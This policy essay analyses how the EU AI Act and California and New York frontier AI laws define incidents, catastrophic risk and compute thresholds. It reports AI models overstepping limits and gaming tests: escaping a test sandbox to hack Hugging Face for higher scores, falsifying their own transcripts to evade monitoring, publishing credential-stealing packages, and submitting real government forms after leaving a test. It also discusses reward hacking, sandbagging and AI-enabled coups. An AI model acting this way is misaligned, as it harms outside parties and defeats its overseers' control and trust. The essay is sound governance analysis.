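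SB 27 would make the exact definition of catastrophic risk less important, because its cap on research computing would apply whether or not anyone could describe a dangerous outcome in advance. SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to identify such an outcome and describe its precautions. A cap suits a danger that people can't foresee in detail, but the state could also slow useful work without showing that it was dangerous. A cap set as a share of total computing power would also let a company double its research by doubling that total.

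Mowshowitz accepts that the bill could seriously slow progress and considers that its purpose. He would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively, but he now thinks self-improving AI may be less than a year away. Readers who expect slower progress will find the case for SB 27 much weaker. The case for AB 1's wider definition depends less on timing, because assessing a danger early is far less of a burden than slowing research to prevent it.

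## Which incidents count as safety incidents

The frontier AI laws require developers to report certain events to regulators. The AI Act calls these events "serious incidents", while California and New York call them "critical safety incidents". Both terms mostly cover harm that has already happened. Researchers also want to know about failures that did little damage but could have done much more, and one such failure tested both definitions in July 2026.

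### What each law counts

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems. Lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 but did not adapt the definition, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. Providers of models with systemic risk must therefore use the same definition to decide which incidents to report to the AI Office "without undue delay".

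California's SB 53 defines its four kinds of critical safety incident with frontier models in mind, but three of the four still require harm.

| Law | Reportable event | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Death or serious harm to a person's health | Yes |
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| AI Act | Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | A legal breach is enough |
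| AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |
| SB 53 | Unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | Yes |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Yes, on a very large scale |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Yes |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

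Under California's list, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would probably have nothing to report until somebody got hurt. The law sets no minimum for "bodily injury", so a model that escapes its developer's control and breaks one warehouse worker's finger causes a reportable incident. An escaped model that breaks into fifty companies may not. News reports often wrongly describe the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion as applying to every kind of incident.

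In Europe, an incident that leads "directly or indirectly" to a single death counts as a serious incident. If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself and he does, the provider of the underlying model may therefore have to report it, although the causal link could be hard to establish. In California, the same death would count as a critical safety incident only if the developer had lost control of the model or the death was part of a much larger disaster.

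### The Hugging Face breach under California's law

During a test of hacking skill, several of OpenAI's models left an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on the test and obtained information that raised their scores. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

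According to LawAI, about 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, were also involved. Researchers would call this a loss of control in the ordinary sense, because the models did something their developer had tried to prevent and kept doing it for days.

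Nobody has reported that the models stole a frontier model's weights. Even if the models had stolen them, the clause on access to weights would not apply, because nobody was injured.

The incident does not appear to count as harm from a catastrophic risk. The models' conduct matched two types on the law's list, an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control, but there were no casualties and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

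*Loss of control.* This clause describes the event well until its last five words, "causing death or bodily injury".

The deception clause is the only one that might have applied. Some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity, which looks like a deceptive technique against monitoring. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking and the models attacked a company that was not part of it. The clause also requires that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A regulator could say it obviously did, since models had attacked a real company while hiding what they were doing. OpenAI could reply that the falsified transcripts, taken alone, made no catastrophe more likely. LawAI thinks a developer can't make this judgement with confidence.

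California's law might not have applied to OpenAI's internal model, which was mainly responsible for the incident. A critical safety incident must involve a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public data don't show whether the internal model passed that threshold. Under the law, developers of other foundation models are only "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents.

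Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wants to amend the law, says it is unclear whether this and other recent incidents met the threshold. Her office's description seems more accurate, given the deception clause. But a developer that reads the law as narrowly as state officials do will not report such an incident.

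Earlier bills defined safety incidents more broadly. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act both included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Booth quotes Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as saying that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure and that the final one "allows companies to hide events like this". Bores is probably right about the earlier version, although disclosure under it also depended on somebody deciding that the risk had increased.

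### Why the European duty was uncertain

OpenAI did notify the EU AI Office, but it is not clear that the European rule required this, so the notification may not show that the rule works better.

Nobody died or fell ill because of the breach. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The only remaining category is "serious harm to property". LawAI says that "property" appears to mean physical objects in rules written for AI systems, and the breach damaged none. California defines property as "tangible or intangible", but its damage threshold is so high that the wider meaning rarely matters. A law that combined California's definition of property with Europe's threshold of "serious harm" would have been much more likely to cover the breach.

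Before the breach, the European Commission had already said in its guidelines on general-purpose models that a "serious incident" includes "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". It gives cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as examples. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, contains a similar rule and gives signatories five days to report such a breach. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission's interpretation matters because only the Commission enforces these rules.

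It is also unclear whether a breach "related to the model" includes an attack *by* the model. The obvious case is a thief who breaks in and copies the weights. LawAI argues that the word "self" in "self-exfiltration" shows that the model can be the attacker. The Code supports this reading because it treats cyber offence by a model as a systemic risk. The reading is reasonable, though a company facing a fine could fairly argue that Article 3(49) doesn't state this. The guidelines don't explain what makes a breach "serious" either.

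The last difficulty is that the AI Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the internal model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol went on public sale on 9 July, after the incident began but before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. If Sol counts as being on the market in time, its involvement brings the incident under the Act, because an indirect contribution is enough. LawAI argues that the report must then also describe the internal model, since a report that left it out would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act requires.

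OpenAI's duty to report the breach may therefore have depended on a product launch unrelated to the danger. If the internal model had acted alone, the same breach might not have been reportable.

Two other incidents suggest that companies don't always choose the broad reading. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software components, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The Commission also had no power to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so a company risked little by not reporting an incident in May or June.

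### Why researchers value near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. The Hugging Face breach was both, since it did limited harm to one company, and the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have killed people.

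A fatal crash in 1974 showed the value of reporting near misses. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. Weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up a confidential system through which crews could report such errors. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days.

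Under SB 53, state officials may pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. LawAI points out that this doesn't include other developers exposed to the same failure. This gap is like the one between United and TWA. The public sees only a yearly summary.

Near misses also give regulators much more evidence. Suppose that one escape in a hundred injures somebody. Under a law that counts only injuries, the chance that a regulator hears nothing about the first 50 escapes is

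0.99^50 ≈ 61%.

With near-miss reporting, the regulator would have 50 cases to study by then. This is plausible, since an anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorized access during an internal deployment. A researcher having lunch in a park found out when the model sent an email.

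Aviation is an imperfect model. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in dangerous industries serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals need opposite designs. People report mistakes more freely if nobody will punish them, but a regulator that never punishes can't hold a careless company responsible. The FAA therefore runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, technicians, controllers and others, alongside its enforcement powers.

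In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the breach (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). The case may be justified, but because OpenAI had disclosed the incident, the lawsuit could discourage other companies from disclosing embarrassing incidents that they have no clear duty to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends testing a "safe harbour" that would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. The Code of Practice offers a much weaker protection, under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

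### Proposed repairs

LawAI's main proposal is to replace judgements about risk with events that a developer can observe. Its amended definition for California would make each of these reportable, whether or not any harm follows:

- someone gains access to unreleased model weights without permission, alters them or copies them out
- a model gets around the controls its developer has placed on it
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own
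- critical infrastructure is damaged or disrupted

The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify under the second and third, as would a model that secretly disabled its monitoring. Nobody would have to decide whether catastrophe had become more likely. LawAI would also lower the harm threshold in the catastrophic-risk categories to a single death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, if a model materially contributed. A chemical weapons attack that killed three people would then be reportable if a model gave expert help. At present, such an attack would usually be far too small to report.

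Two further changes would make the reporting duty harder to evade. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including a dangerous model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they could no longer avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

OpenAI asked for something similar in August 2026, when it said California should require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller rivals would find the monitoring harder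 to afford. The suspicion is fair, but the proposal addresses a real weakness. Booth's source at OpenAI said the company closely monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

In September, Governor Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). One change was to update the definition of "critical safety incident" to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported. The order does not change the definition, because only the legislature can. Newsom also asked about independent checks on safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for frontier models, the latter an idea from the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI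 safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

The agency's report followed on 18 November. It recommends wider incident reporting, verified shutdown procedures and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Few if any of these would have been reportable under officials' reading of SB 53.

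AB 1, the bill introduced on 7 December, would turn part of this into law. Bauer-Kahan's office says the bill would extend reporting to the loss-of-control incidents of the summer and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. If lives were at imminent risk, a developer would have one hour to tell an authority, down from 24. The shorter deadlines make sense for an attack still under way. In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack before it knew who was responsible, and with an early report it might have known whom to call. But a developer knows little in the first day, so a 24-hour rule works well only if a fuller report must follow, and SB 53 makes amended reports optional.

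The European rules could be easier to fix, because the Commission can amend its guidelines without new legislation. LawAI wants the Commission to state explicitly in the guidelines that attacks by a model count, and to include near misses that show a material increase in systemic risk. Extending the duty to models that companies never put on the market would be harder, and LawAI is unsure whether the Act's text allows it.

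In October the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

### Would a broad duty flood regulators?

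Under a broad reporting duty, companies that face fines for missing a report but none for filing a useless one will report everything. American banks are in roughly this position with suspicious transactions. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

AI agents could produce large numbers of minor incidents. A coding agent that finds a way around a permission prompt to finish a harmless task has technically got around its developer's controls. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 involves a workaround like this. That would be 100 incidents a day, or more than 36,000 a year, and a small state office would struggle to find any serious ones among them. Counts of minor incidents can also give false comfort. Before the explosion that killed 15 people at BP's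 Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe.

A vague duty can also stall before it produces any reports. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point in comments on a federal proposal that uses the phrase "critical safety incident". It adds that until such terms are settled, nobody knows whether the duty is enforceable.

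A reporting duty can be broad without treating every event alike. Very few companies train frontier models, and each could send its minor incidents in a single periodic summary. The confidential aviation system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and remains useful because analysts sort them and publish the patterns. A workable rule for AI might require an immediate report when a model acts without permission on systems outside the company, when weights leave a secure environment, or when a model disables its monitoring. The permission prompts could go into a quarterly summary. LawAI would also let California's emergency services office add categories by regulation, and the office could use the same power to remove categories that produced unhelpful reports.

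Sorting incidents by the damage they did would be a mistake. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised. The harm was trivial, so a busy official might have deleted the report. But the model had moved from a test to the real world without anyone telling it to, which is also how the Hugging Face breach began.

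## Why legal definitions differ from research definitions

A researcher can study 20 mistaken visa applications without deciding whether anyone broke a rule. But a legislator who wants companies to report such events has to decide who must report, how the state could prove a breach, and whether the state may impose the duty at all, and then needs enough votes to pass the law. Each of these constraints has shaped the wording of AI safety laws.

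### Fair notice

Frontier AI laws use the number of computing operations mainly so that a company can tell in advance whether the laws cover it. Before training, nobody can say exactly what a model will be able to do, but training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the AI Act's recitals, as cited by Pinsent Masons.

California applies the same reasoning when it reviews SB 53's definitions. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. A definition such as "a model capable of deceiving its developer" would do badly on all three criteria.

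New York Governor Hochul had a similar complaint about the original RAISE Act. In a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she said the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

### Proof in court

A researcher can call a model dangerous without blaming anybody, but to hold a company liable, a court needs a link between the company's conduct and a harm. That link is hard to establish when another person did the harm.

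The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the repealed text of New York's law, attributed such harm to a developer only when three conditions held. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm through a different design, better security or other safety measures.

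Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot's advice to kill 120 people with a nerve agent. A developer with 100 million users could argue that an attack by one of them was possible but not probable. The 2026 text replaced these conditions with California's test of a material contribution. A material contribution is easier to prove, but a court must still be able to trace it. Such wording is poorly suited to gradual harms with thousands of small causes, even if researchers take those harms seriously.

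### Limits on a lawmaker's powers

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. It relied on its internal-market powers to pass the AI Act, so a risk must affect the Union market to count as systemic, a condition that the European Commission (2025) repeats in its guidelines on general-purpose models. Researchers would not define a dangerous model by its effect on a market. The treaties also leave national security to the member states, so the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

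American state laws have different limits. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The New York State Senate (2026) text applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

Free-speech law probably influenced the wording too, although this is harder to show. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form. Neither the exclusion nor the Act's findings mention the First Amendment, but a law that treated a model as dangerous for repeating a textbook would invite a legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. A definition based on weapons, crimes and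 loss of control is easier to defend in court than one based on harmful content. Free-speech law still leaves room for regulation. Courts have upheld a ban on distributing software that breaks copy protection, even though computer code can count as expression.

### Wording from older laws and research

Drafters often start from wording that courts and officials already know. The AI Act took its definition of risk from product safety and the term "systemic risk" from finance and platform law. Like the Digital Services Act, it also uses a number to single out the largest companies. Cavello and colleagues compare the AI Act's compute threshold with the 45 million monthly users that make a platform "very large".

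One handbook traces the term "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's order to controls on nuclear and biological technology. Under those controls, the presence of uranium or a listed pathogen is a sign that an activity should be monitored, and the order used large amounts of computation in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can copy them again, while uranium is hard to produce and fairly easy to track.

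Some legal definitions borrow a research term and change its meaning. Stanford researchers coined "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data, generally using a method called self-supervision, that people can adapt to many tasks. California left out the training method, which might go out of date, and added that the model must be "designed for generality of output". Its definition therefore depends on what the developer designed the model to do, as well as what people can adapt it to do.

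### Bargaining

SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said he wanted the bill to impose duties on only "a small number of well-resourced companies". According to Cavello and colleagues, Anthropic endorsed the bill after being substantially involved in it, while OpenAI and several industry groups pushed back. The California State Assembly analysis lists the trade group TechNet among those that opposed the bill unless it was amended, though some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

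Legislators also had doubts. While the bill was pending, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for now, though possibly existential. That view fits a law that requires disclosure from a few companies.

New York's amendment changed whom the law covers. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law identified large developers by their spending on computation, while the amended law uses revenue. The amendment also removed a clause on smaller models distilled from larger ones.

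In Europe, France and Germany pressed for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, so a change that helps companies isn't necessarily bad. We can rarely prove that lobbying produced a particular clause, but these negotiations clearly involved more than the accuracy of the definition.

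### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares badly drafted laws with badly specified AI systems. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would finish the race to get them. The agent found it could score more by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses again and again, while hitting other boats and sometimes catching fire.

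A law is misspecified in the same way if it regulates something measurable instead of its real purpose and fails to serve that purpose once people obey it and courts enforce it.

One of the paper's cases is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which was meant to get music companies royalties when people bought equipment for making digital copies. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common and wrote detailed rules for them, but the Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the music industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a court held that the law did not apply because the Rio copied its files from a hard drive. The law therefore failed to achieve its purpose, although the Rio's maker had not broken it, and the court accepted that any manufacturer could now avoid it by passing the music through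 a computer.

A rule can also cover too much. In 2011 Nevada defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it included new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal and replace the law.

### Two models near the threshold

A compute threshold has the same weakness, since legislators are worried about dangerous abilities and the law counts operations. Take two models with 800 billion weights each. By the usual rule of thumb, training one on 20 trillion tokens and the other on 21 trillion requires

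6 × (8 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

6 × (8 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26 operations.

The second model, trained on 5% more data, would be barely distinguishable from the first. But only the second counts as a frontier model under the California and New York laws, so a company that trained nothing larger than the first would have no obligations under either. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count toward the threshold, so another 5 × 10^24 operations of such training would make the first model a frontier model too.

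If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, then after four years a developer could match the second model with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. The real rate may be faster or slower, but DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 was already below that threshold, and it came close to the leading American models of the time on many benchmarks. It uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

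Distillation is faster still. Suppose the second model writes 10 trillion tokens, and its developer uses them to train a new model with 100 billion weights. That training takes 6 × 10^24 operations, and the new, smaller model may keep much of the second model's ability.

| Model | Operations | Frontier model in California and New York? | Presumed systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the American threshold | 9.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
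| Just above it | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Equal ability, four years later | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Distilled | 6 × 10^24, plus 1.6 × 10^25 to write the training text | Probably not | Yes, if the text counts |

The European answer on distillation differs because Recital 111 of the AI Act counts computation spent on generating synthetic training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per model weight, so producing the text was enough to exceed the European threshold. A rival that bought the same text through an ordinary customer account might not know how many operations went into it.

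New York's original law would have covered the distilled model if its training cost more than $5 million. The training would cost about $8.3 million at $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

Thresholds also cover more models than intended as computing gets cheaper. At the same prices, a model just above the American threshold costs about $140 million to train. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* says that the amount of computation a given sum buys has historically doubled about every two years. On that trend, the same training run would cost $35 million after four years, and many more companies could afford it, though the resulting model would by then be unremarkable. The threshold would cover these models but miss equally capable ones trained with less computation.

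Training computation is also a poor measure of what happens after training. Cavello and colleagues note that SB 53's count may leave out the computation a model uses to reason through a problem once it is in use. It may also miss several small models that work together. American export controls in the 1990s had a similar gap, because buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most restricted supercomputers.

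### Who can move the threshold

The EU's threshold is the easiest to change. *Article 51* provides that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This makes updating a duty, but the Commission largely decides when an update is necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

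California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new figure to the legislature. New York's new office may use its yearly reports, which begin in 2028, to recommend changes. It can also add reporting requirements by regulation, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute. The office can therefore probably change what covered companies must report more easily than it can change which companies are covered.

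The Institute for Law & AI suggests stating a law's purpose in its text so that courts can interpret unclear words in light of it. SB 53 includes an instruction to read it liberally to serve its purposes. That may help with a word such as "material", but it cannot bring a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations above a threshold of 10^26.

### Three ways to draft

| Method | Example | What it gains | What it loses |
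|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | More than 10^26 training operations | Companies know early whether the law covers them, and there is little to dispute | It drifts away from the danger, and companies can stay just below it |
| List of observable events | A model disables its monitoring | Nobody has to estimate a risk or prove a motive | It works only after something has happened, and misses events not on the list |
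| Broad standard, filled in by a regulator | "High impact capabilities" | It can cover a cheap but dangerous model | Companies face uncertainty, and much depends on the regulator |

Laws use fixed numbers for the same reason that roads have speed limits. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. A fixed threshold will misclassify some cases, and how much of this error is tolerable depends on the duty the threshold triggers. A low threshold does little harm if crossing it only means publishing a short report, but an arbitrary line is much harder to defend if crossing it means a ban.

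Event lists, such as the one LawAI proposes for incident reports, work well for duties to report or to stop using a model. But a company can't easily use them to determine before training that it needs safeguards. They also give companies an incentive not to look for the listed events, unless the law also requires monitoring.

Broad standards have a mixed record. American antitrust law began with a short ban on agreements "in restraint of trade", and courts have worked out the details over more than a century. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans access to computers "without authorization", has worked less well. Read literally, it made breaking a website's terms of service a crime, and prosecutors charged several people for doing so before courts narrowed the law's reach.

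A regulator applying a standard to AI also needs good tests. Article 51, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission use "indicators and benchmarks" to judge high-impact capabilities. But Gasser (2026) warns in *AI's Measurement Trap* that developers now organise whole development pipelines around benchmarks and safety audits, and that this pressure makes the measures worse. A capability test can therefore become a misspecified rule too, especially if a model can deliberately underperform.

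The methods work better together. A low numerical threshold can determine which companies must test their models, a standard can cover dangerous models that fall below it, and listed events can trigger urgent duties. The EU already pairs a threshold with a standard, and SB 53's failure to do so is its biggest drafting weakness.

### Is the difference a fault?

Many lawyers would say legal and research definitions should differ. Researchers use definitions to find out what is dangerous, so theirs can be tentative and change with each discovery. Companies and courts have to act on a legal definition, and people may lose money under it. Cavello and colleagues accordingly treat definitions as legal tools and assume no single definition of AI is correct.

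This defence is partly right, because it would be unfair to fine a company for failing to control "misalignment" while researchers still disagree about how to measure it. But it justifies only the differences that help enforcement, and several don't. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. It is usually easier to prove a theft than to prove that the theft caused an injury, so this condition makes the law both narrower and harder to enforce. New York's distillation clause used a test based on costs that developers could have calculated, so removing the clause did little to give them fairer notice.

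Supporters of these laws can argue that none would have been enacted without a narrow definition, and the veto of SB 1047 makes that a serious argument. But it is a political argument, and it weakens as circumstances change. The enforcement argument for using training computation as a stand-in for danger also stops holding if nobody updates the measure. A speed limit stays useful because fast driving is still dangerous, but the link between training computation and danger changes every year.

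The defence also fails when people take a legal term as a description of the world. A developer could truthfully report that its model poses no "catastrophic risk" under SB 53, even if a skilled hacker could use the model to shut down a power grid. Most readers of the report, unlike a lawyer, would not know to check the definition.

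## Whether the definitions leave catastrophic risks unregulated

Other laws may still cover a danger that the AI safety definitions miss, such as the hacker's attack on the power grid. The claim that legal definitions leave catastrophic risks unregulated rests on three premises:

1. Some routes to catastrophe fall outside every legal definition.
2. A risk outside the definitions triggers no duty.
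3. No other law fills the space.

Each premise is partly true. The claim is strongest for slow loss of human influence and for seizures of power, and weakest for help with weapons. It also leaves out a different problem, that the laws impose very light duties for some of the risks they do name.

### Ten routes to catastrophe

In the table, "named" means a text explicitly covers the route, "arguable" means broader wording might cover it, and "absent" means neither applies. The EU column includes the voluntary Code of Practice. Section numbers in the state column are California's, but the New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly texts define catastrophic risk in the same words. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre.

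| Route | EU | State laws | Federal measures | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons assistance | Named: Code, Appendix 1.4 | Named: § 22757.11(c)(1)(A) | Named: CAISSI's remit | Named: NIST AI 600-1, weapons |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Named: Code, Appendix 1.4 | Named: § 22757.11(c)(1)(B) | Named: Order 14409, "advanced cyber capabilities" | Arguable: NIST AI 600-1, information security |
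| Loss of control of a released model | Named: Code, Appendix 1.4 | Named: § 22757.11(c)(1)(C) | Arguable: "such as" in CAISSI's remit | Arguable: ISO/IEC 22989, controllability |
| Loss of control in internal use | Arguable: Article 2(8), recital 97 | Named: § 22757.12(a)(10) | Arguable: voluntary practices on incidents in training and testing | Arguable: ISO/IEC 22989, controllability |
| AI that automates AI research | Named: Code, Appendix 1.3 | Absent, unless it leads to a listed incident | Arguable: "such as" in CAISSI's remit | Absent |
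| Slow loss of human influence | Arguable: Article 3(65), "society as a whole" | Absent: "single incident" | Absent | Arguable: NIST AI 600-1, over-reliance |
| Seizure of power by a group using AI | Arguable: Code, Appendix 1.1, "concentration of power" | Absent, unless it involves listed conduct | Absent | Absent |
| Harm from many interacting agents | Named: Code, Appendix 1.3 | Arguable, if one agent's conduct is on the list | Absent | Absent |
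| Dangerous models below the compute threshold | Named: Article 51(1)(b) | Absent from the main duties: § 22757.11(i) | Named for hacking only: Order 14409 | Arguable: NIST AI 600-1 has no size limit |
| Military use | Absent: Article 2(3) | Absent for lawful federal activity: § 22757.11(c)(2)(B) | Named: Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Absent |

Every row is covered in at least one of the four columns, so the first premise is false if "every definition" includes the arguable ones. But no text names the slow loss of human influence or a seizure of power, and American law has almost nothing on either. The European coverage also depends heavily on the Code, which doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. Meta declined to sign when it came out in 2025. A company that hasn't signed must still assess systemic risks, but it can dispute what Article 3(65) means, and the Code's four specified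 risks don't settle the question.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* why AI might make it easier to seize power. Coups need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they sometimes refuse. In August 1991 a coup attempt in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. A leader with AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials, and that obeyed only the leader, would need far fewer willing people. California's definition fits this case badly. If the plotters closely supervise armed drones that kill 500 people, the drones have "meaningful human oversight" and haven't evaded anyone's control, so the parts of the definition about oversight and control don't apply. A head of government could also claim that the operation was lawful federal activity.

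The states' main duties don't cover models below the compute threshold, but California has a small exception. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the whistleblower provisions' definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, not only frontier models. A safety employee at a frontier developer is therefore legally protected when reporting a dangerous small model. An employee of a company that trains only small models can't rely on these provisions, because that company isn't a frontier developer.

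Military use is the largest deliberate exclusion. The EU exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, but a commercial model that armies also use remains subject to the rules for models. In the United States, the 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can change this internal policy. A developer's contract can impose further limits, but the government may refuse them. In 2026 Anthropic would not let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and the department excluded the company from parts of its supply chain. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

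### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, starts from the premise that institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight in armies and pass on ideas. People also steer economies, governments and cultures deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The paper warns that this steering may weaken too once AI removes the need for people.

If a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending, a long general strike would threaten most of its income. If AI companies later supply 90% of the revenue, the same strike would threaten only a tenth, and ministers would have less reason to give in. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their citizens. It also argues that when people lose influence in one area, they are more likely to lose it in others. Companies run largely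 by AI could use their wealth to influence law, and people who get their news and companionship from AI might be slower to object.

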